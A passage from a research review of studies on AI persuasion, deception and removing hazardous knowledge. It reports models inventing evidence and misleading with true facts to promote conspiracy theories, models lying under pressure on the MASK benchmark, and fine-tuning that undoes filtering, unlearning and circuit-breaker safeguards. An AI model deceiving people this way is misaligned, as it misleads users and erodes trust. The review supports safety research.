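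The extra claims seem to explain only part of the reward model's success. For the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the models gained. The value of a claim may differ between the two comparisons, but the reward model probably also gave higher scores to replies with some other quality, such as better evidence or a clearer argument.

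### The cost in accuracy

The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Among the open-weight models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, as the general view would predict. With changes in later training, persuasiveness and accuracy no longer rose together.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate |
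|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to the Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

A model's persuasiveness could rise while its accuracy fell, or hardly change while its accuracy rose. If both reflected only how capable a model was, they should have moved together. But accuracy in a conversation depends partly on what a model tends to say, because it can make a doubtful claim even when it has better information. The newer GPT-4o therefore did not necessarily know less than the older one.

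The models' claims were also less accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt than with other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but it was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and start to use weaker ones.

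The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, its training, the prompt and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. Someone who uses a model only to persuade people may therefore spread misinformation without asking for it.

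### Training on simulated audiences

Few developers can pay tens of thousands of people to argue with a model. Other researchers have made training for persuasion much cheaper by using language models as the audience.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages on the same subject. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

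The gains were modest. Simulated audiences chose the trained model's message over the original model's between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the model, task and method. El and Zou tested only the Llama model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

Imitating successful messages seems to have worked somewhat better here than in the British experiments. A likely reason is that 20 votes between two messages on the same subject indicate quality more reliably than one person's change of mind. The simulated audience may also have had more predictable tastes than real people.

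Training for approval also changed how often the models wrote falsehoods, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. With the second method, the rate of disinformation GPT-4o found in campaign statements rose from 5.70% to 7.23% for Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. In social media posts, the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The opposite results on social media suggest that some of the training produced disinformation as a side effect, and that pleasing an audience doesn't require it.

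El and Zou trained only a small set of parameters, using about a thousand subjects for each task. So little training is unlikely to have created a new persuasive ability. It more likely changed which existing ways of writing the model used. Their main results do not cover mathematics or general knowledge, so they cannot show whether those abilities stayed the same.

General ability still seems to limit what such training can achieve. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports training a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful replies. A larger Llama model played the listener. After training on about 2,700 examples, the small model was significantly more persuasive than before but still less persuasive than the leading models.

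Simulated listeners are a weak point in all this work because a model may learn to convince another language model rather than a person. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, name two main obstacles: simulating listeners realistically, and learning which replies helped when the only reward comes at the end of a conversation. They therefore estimate the simulated listener's state of mind after every turn, using the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Better methods of this kind could make small models considerably more persuasive, but experiments with people would have to confirm this.

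### Amplifying an ability and deleting it

People can thus raise a model's persuasiveness without a matching rise in its other abilities, which rules out the view that persuasiveness is purely a general skill. But a developer who wants a safer model needs to lower persuasiveness separately from those other abilities, and none of these experiments did that.

The reward model only chose among replies that the persuading model had written, so the small Llama model could already write the better replies, though it also wrote worse ones. Removing the reward model would therefore take the small Llama model back to about 6 points, not to zero. Going back to the older GPT-4o would undo the newer version's gain but still leave a model that moves opinion by 8.62 points.

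A developer could reverse the selection and send users the least persuasive of the twelve replies. This might work for a company that controls its own chatbot, but many of the lowest-scoring replies would probably be vague or beside the point. Anyone who downloaded the model could also run it without the reward model and get all twelve replies.

Training the model to write replies that the reward model scores poorly would build the change into its parameters. This training might also make the model worse at explaining things, because a persuasive reply is often just a well-informed one. El and Zou's results suggest that a little further training might reverse the change.

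The developer would then have to test the model with more than a basic prompt. A model that seems unpersuasive with that prompt might be much more persuasive when told to use evidence, or when a reward model chooses among its replies.

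## Does arguing for a falsehood take different abilities from arguing for a truth?

A model could get worse at promoting falsehoods but stay good at honest persuasion, such as explaining why a vaccine is safe, only if arguing for a falsehood takes some ability that arguing for a truth does not. Experiments on political persuasion can't settle whether it does, because they test positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, that are neither true nor false.

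Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a more direct test. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Within each experiment, the two sets of instructions differed only in the side the model had to take. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant arguing for a falsehood.

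### Belief rose as easily as it fell

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had fine-tuned to remove nearly all of its refusals. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when this model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

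Costello and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, which had OpenAI's safeguards. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, and again the difference was not significant. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemtrails (aircraft trails that supposedly contain chemicals) to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

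Participants also thought slightly better of the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model's, and were more likely to say that it had told them something new. Its task was socially easier because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

Similar averages don't prove that the model used one ability for both tasks, because two separate abilities could happen to be equally strong. Knowing what the model did differently when it argued for a falsehood helps distinguish these possibilities.

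### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of claims in all three experiments from 0 to 100, and claims scoring below 40 counted as false.

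| Version of GPT-4o | Side it argued | Change in belief | Average accuracy of its claims | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | For the theory | +13.6 points | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Safeguards removed | Against | −12.1 points | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard | For the theory | +11.9 points | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard | Against | −12.9 points | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | For the theory | +4.55 points | 85.6 | 5.9% |
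| Standard, told to be accurate | Against | −10.98 points | 89.9 | 4.0% |

The new instruction cut the increase in belief by more than half and left debunking almost as effective as before. It contained no facts about any conspiracy theory, so GPT-4o must already have been able to distinguish true claims from false ones, at least roughly, to follow it. It therefore made most of its false claims in the second experiment because the prompt allowed them, not because it couldn't distinguish them from true ones. Jones and Bergen call this strategic deception, in which a system that can produce true output misleads when its instructions or rewards favour doing so.

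Part of the drop came from the model arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

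Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller effect largely to conversations in which the model changed sides. But even when the model argued for the theory, its effect was between 7 and 8 points, or 64% of its effect in the second experiment. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop, and changes of side for the rest.

Invented evidence therefore seems to account for about a third of the effect. In the British experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. A likely reason is that most political questions have plenty of true evidence on both sides, whereas a false conspiracy theory has much less to support it, so inventing evidence helps more.

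People can also identify and count fabrications, and here a prompt made them much rarer without a significant loss in honest persuasion. Fabrication is therefore the most separable part of misinformation writing in any of these experiments. But the instruction changed the model's tendencies, not its abilities, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove the instruction or allow the model to invent evidence again.

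The third experiment has some weaknesses. Costello and colleagues registered the other experiments in advance but not this one, and they compared it with experiments on different people. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment, although age did not predict how easily the models persuaded people. The researchers also changed the prompt in two ways at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from demanding accuracy and how much from no longer inviting the model to make things up.

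### Misleading people with true facts

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.55 points. It used mostly true claims, emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

Paltering also worked without the instruction. In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate. When GPT-4o was promoting the theory, these conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly the same as the average for all conversations promoting a theory. They may have been about the theories with the most real evidence, which would make true claims more persuasive. Still, a model does not need many false claims to promote a false conclusion.

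Choosing true facts that favour one side and arranging them to point to a conclusion is much harder to separate from honest argument. A defence lawyer does this, and so does a model debunking a conspiracy theory. A model could choose and arrange facts in the same way whether the conclusion is true or false.

Tests of deception mostly overlook paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides deceptive output into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", its term for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. The paper reviews 50 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). All 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. A developer could therefore remove nearly all fabrication, score well on these tests, and still have a model that misleads people effectively.

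Arguing for conspiracy theories may draw on a separate store of knowledge, but debunking them requires much of the same knowledge. Many participants chose famous theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or the Moon landings, and GPT-4o had probably been trained on a great deal of writing by people who believe them. Removing that material might weaken its case for the theories. But Jones and Bergen report that a model in an earlier experiment talked people out of conspiracy theories partly because it was familiar with obscure versions of them. A model that had never been trained on the claims about the Moon landing photographs would have difficulty explaining what is wrong with them.

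### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models, which were among the most advanced then available and had their normal safeguards. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the four usually promoted the theory when instructed to.

| Model | How often it tried to promote the theory when told to | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
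|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88.6% |

On average, these three models raised or lowered belief by about 20 points. The standard GPT-4o had raised it by about 12 and lowered it by about 13. Both effects grew by a similar amount from the older model to the newer ones, as we would expect if the skill is general. But the newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation and talked to different people, so better argument may not be the only cause.

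The ranking of the three models fits the general-skill view less well. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at promoting conspiracy theories and the worst at debunking them, while Gemini 3 Pro was the worst at promoting them and the best at debunking them. If both tasks relied on a single ability, the two rankings should match. This is weak evidence, because there were only three models, the margins of error were wide, and Gemini's lower compliance probably reduced its score for promoting theories. But the result is consistent with the two tasks requiring somewhat different abilities.

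Claude Opus 4.6 also made far fewer false claims than the other two and was at least as persuasive. Inventing evidence helped GPT-4o, but a model that invented more than the others was not more persuasive than they were.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among participants who were supposed to hear the case for it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

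GPT-5.2's results show that a very capable model can decline to mislead while remaining a good debunker. They don't show that it lacks the ability to mislead, for the same reason that GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections in the False Claim test didn't show this about that model. To find out how persuasive GPT-5.2 could be, someone would have to fine-tune it to comply, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o before the first experiment.

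### Why truth sometimes had the advantage

The average effects were similar, but in the first experiment debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved 7% that far. Debunking persuaded some people to abandon the theory almost completely, while promoting it more often persuaded people that it might be true.

The rating scale may explain part of this. A participant's belief could rise by 40 points only if it started at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if it started at 40 or above. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

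Corrections also worked. After the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told the participant that the model had probably used false information. A second copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails dropped to 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the debunking case also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

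These corrections came immediately, with a full record of what the model had said and an admission that it had misled people. Few victims of real misinformation receive such corrections. The contest was also uneven, because nobody used new false claims to try to persuade the corrected participants of the theory again.

The largest difference was in what people said they would post online. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant for either model, and Gemini had an even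 smaller effect.

People may be more careful about what they say in public, since sharing a false story can damage their reputation. This caution affects how much harm a persuasive model can do, but it is a fact about the audience. The other asymmetries can also be explained without assuming the model has two abilities, just as a good barrister uses the same skills in every case but wins more often when the case is strong.

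### Persuading people to give the wrong answer

Conspiracy theories are unusual, so a test with ordinary facts is useful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

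People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose 12.2 points to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and fell 15.1 points to 55.1% when Claude argued for a wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Claude was more persuasive than they were in both directions, which would be expected if arguing for truths and arguing for falsehoods take the same ability.

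Claude lowered quiz accuracy by 15.1 points when arguing for falsehoods and raised it by 12.2 points when arguing for truths, but accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers people would otherwise have got wrong and turned about 22% of those they would have got right into wrong ones, so by that measure it was more persuasive when arguing for truths. This comparison probably isn't fair either, because many people who would have answered wrongly were guessing and had little reason to resist Claude's argument.

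In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 raised participants' accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive. On the questions that both studies used, it was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. That difference may not reflect a special talent for deception, because participants followed truthful advice about 90% of the time whether it came from a person or the model, which left little room for either to do better. DeepSeek and the human persuaders were also tested in separate experiments.

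Liu and colleagues examined which features of the messages might explain Claude's lead over the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Only this confident wording remained a significant explanation when they analysed all the features together. This stylistic habit suits true and false answers equally well, although a developer might be able to reduce it without much harm.

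Claude's deception became less effective as the quiz went on. The rate at which people followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not decline significantly when it argued for right ones. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People showed no such change towards human persuaders.

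Keeping someone's trust through a series of lies may therefore take an ability that telling a single lie doesn't. Claude had no opportunity to show that ability here, because it was randomly assigned when to lie. A persuader free to choose when to lie could tell the truth on nine questions and lie on the tenth.

### Honesty and accuracy

GPT-4o could obey the instruction to be accurate because it had a fairly good idea of what was true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this knowledge separately from honesty. They call a model accurate if its answers to neutral questions are true, and honest if it doesn't contradict those answers under pressure. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour is honest but inaccurate.

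Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, like writing a press statement or a grant proposal. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, to see whether the model answers consistently. If its response to the first prompt contradicts its consistent answer, that response counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do cases where the model has no consistent answer.

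Most of the 30 models lied often. Grok 2 did so in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may exaggerate the link with dishonesty, because larger models give more consistent answers and so can be caught contradicting themselves in more cases.

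Later scores vary even more. On a private set of 500 examples, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard gives Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score of 95.3% when it reasons before answering, and Mistral Medium 3 a score of 42.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3%, or 82.1% when it reasons first. *Smarter models lie less*, a blog post about the leaderboard, argues that more capable models are now more honest, though it acknowledges that the correlation is not very strong and that differences in post-training could explain it. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent study, reports that most of the seven newer models it covers still follow the original downward trend, but that two are far more honest than their size would predict and are also among the most accurate.

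Honesty can therefore vary among models that know roughly the same things, which suggests that it is a propensity that depends on post-training. Accuracy is part of general ability, and removing it to prevent lying would also make the model worse at telling the truth. A high honesty score is also weak evidence of how well a model could lie. *Smarter models lie less* points out that a model can raise its score by dodging the question, and Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses.

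Ren and colleagues also tried to make two older Llama models more honest. Instructing them to be truthful raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training them to bring their internal activity closer to the pattern produced by honest instructions raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Both models still lied in many cases. No human readers took part, so it is unclear whether the remaining lies were less convincing.

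## How removable is hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology?

Scientific knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is more like the melting point of gallium than the leaflet about water meters. It is precise, so a procedure that is nearly right may not work at all. It comes from a small share of a model's training data and is hard to guess. Most people never need it, so a model without it could still write letters, explain tax forms and help with homework. If developers can remove any dangerous ability cleanly, it should be one that depends on this kind of knowledge.

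### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so many researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about related science. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them is more likely to contain dangerous knowledge. The biology questions cover six topics, including virus research with both medical and military uses.

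WMDP tests factual knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that it does not directly measure whether a model could help with an attack, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether the model is safe.

A model can also beat chance on the biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

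### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to find out what a model can do without training on text about hazardous biology. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more text resembling instructions.

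The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out from about 15,000 research papers on the hazardous topics. In the second, a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, checked the flagged documents and let through those that looked harmless. For example, a page telling people to cover their mouths when they cough might mention pathogens without containing any dangerous information.

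The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training (about 35 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% in the final part. In a test that included web pages, the keyword list, which contained terms such as "bioinformatics", caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. A more lenient version, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be hazardous, took out 0.94% of the main training text, so clearly relevant text seems to be rare.

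| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown together | Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keyword list, plus the classifier in the final part of training | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

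Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options, but only about halfway to that level when they could. The remaining advantage over guessing may come from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, or from knowledge that the filter missed.

The general tests covered school and university subjects, everyday reasoning and reading. The strictest filter lowered the average score by about half a point, and the versions with a classifier scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. Most of that gain came from one reading test with no obvious connection to biology, so filtering probably didn't cause it. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss outside biology, though they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

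The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 research papers about the hazardous topics, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted throughout. They lasted more than ten times as long as models with the best available protection added after training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The test was demanding because the papers included some that the experts had used to write the questions.

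The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. It matched filtering on most tests that didn't change the model's parameters. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents might therefore remove the protection by accident.

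In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is a small obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together. Collecting real weapons knowledge would probably take more expertise, and someone with that expertise might not need the model's help.

### When the prompt contains the missing facts

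Filtering only affects what a model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a model can look up the answer. They wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them once from memory and once with the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

The models could therefore still read and use a scientific text, as the general tests would suggest. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, so the two methods work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

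How much this matters depends on who finds the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This seems less convincing for a beginner, who might not know what to search for or understand the paper. A model's ability to use information it is given can also be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could give approved researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and keep everyone else out.

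The weakness is much more serious for misinformation, because someone spreading a falsehood usually supplies it to the model anyway, whereas an attacker who wants hazardous biology has to obtain the missing facts from somewhere.

### Filtering word by word

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for hazardous knowledge, while preserving closely related knowledge of biology.

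They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier used context to mark the medical tokens, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

The placeholder version worked best. With it, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents produced only about a 30-fold gap. The gap widened as the models grew. This is encouraging for using the method on larger models, but commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

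The figure of 7,000 measures how much worse the model was at predicting text. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers to common health questions, graded by a language model, were 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct (the paper gives both figures). Scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably change.

When Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens to reduce a model's knowledge of medicine, its knowledge of biology also fell slightly. For the same loss in medicine, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. A developer who wants to be surer of removing medicine has to accept a greater loss in biology.

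Despite lacking medical knowledge, models with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training, and they did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models had learned to decline questions whenever the words were unfamiliar. However, filtered models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions about neurology and block those about infectious disease.

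Word-by-word filtering was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The version with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery, which may explain the discrepancy, but the durability of document filtering is still uncertain.

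Rathi and Radford mention running disinformation campaigns as an ability that developers would like to remove from a model while keeping its ability to write good prose. They tested only medicine, which has a large vocabulary of its own that a classifier can learn to recognise. But a leaflet that blames water meters for headaches uses almost the same words as one that says the meters are harmless.

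### A test on protein models

Filtering could work for text and fail for other kinds of scientific data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that learn from proteins instead of sentences. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as an ordinary language model predicts missing words. Biologists use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

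The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and others on only the non-viral ones. They then used a rank correlation to compare the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements.

| Proteins tested | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, unfiltered | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, viral proteins left out |
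|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement on other proteins. It also had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with text. This is one of the clearest examples of a separable ability in these experiments, although one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss and the predictions for some other families hardly changed.

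However, the protection was weak. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker could easily find it. The cost rose with the size of the model and might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

Training on data that the filter allowed brought back some of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, though it still did worse than an unfiltered model with the same extra training. Some of what the model needed to know about viruses was therefore general knowledge about proteins, which a filter aimed at viruses would not remove.

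Maiwald and colleagues also question how durable filtering is for ordinary language models. They estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and conclude that filtering could be undone for less than $100. This may be too pessimistic, because *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models were still resisting the fine-tuning at the end of the run. Both papers agree that computing time is cheap, so the protection depends largely on whether attackers can get the data.

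For the protein results, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. They also measured how well the models make predictions about viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer can train a model on hazardous text, rather than discard it, and control which parameters store the knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) set aside some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as part of that subject changes only those parameters, which the developer can erase before releasing the model.

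This could help with text that the labelling misses. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the parameters set aside for it, apparently because those parameters had already begun to specialise in the subject. By contrast, any hazardous document that a filter misses trains the whole model.

They compared their method with a light filter that removed only biology articles, and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. These filters show the problem with drawing a boundary around any subject. The light filter misses biology in medical articles, and the strict one removes a lot of harmless medicine.

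Maiwald and colleagues also note that removable parameters allow one training run to produce two models. A developer could give the complete model to approved researchers and release the one without those parameters to everyone else.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to apply the idea to an existing model. The method is designed for models that contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Further training on hazardous text changes only a few chosen experts. Training on ordinary text changes the other experts while the chosen ones are switched off, so any hazardous knowledge in the others should fade from lack of use. The developer can then delete the chosen experts. But the method doesn't change the parts of the model that process every token, so any hazardous knowledge in those parts would remain.

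All these methods require someone to identify which text belongs to the unwanted subject. This is possible for biology, although some texts are borderline. It is much harder for persuasive writing.

### Do facts return after unlearning?

Filtering and removable parameters require control over training, which is expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used the retraining test described earlier to check whether unlearning erases facts or only hides them.

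The researchers divided each set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

They compared the result with the original model, which they retrained in the same way:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group ÷ accuracy of the original model on the fifth group

Most of their experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. The first, a common one, trained the model to predict the unwanted text badly. The second, RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity when it read that text. The third trained the model on wrong answers.

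Three of the sets contained facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, questions from school and university subjects, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Every method had a recovery rate above 88% on all three.

Guessing inflates this recovery rate somewhat. If the original model got 60% of four-choice questions right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model got about 53%. Guessing alone would get 25%, so about four-fifths of the real knowledge would still have come back.

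Stronger unlearning didn't erase the facts either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Even then, retraining restored much of its accuracy on the historical dates targeted for removal.

The result was different for the fourth set, which contained invented names and birthdays. Deeb and Roger first reported that these facts returned as well, but some names in the original dataset mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they corrected this and repeated the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, although it remained high for RMU. Accuracy for those two methods was therefore also below 35%, since the original model could not have scored above 100%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining,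 so the two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the information.

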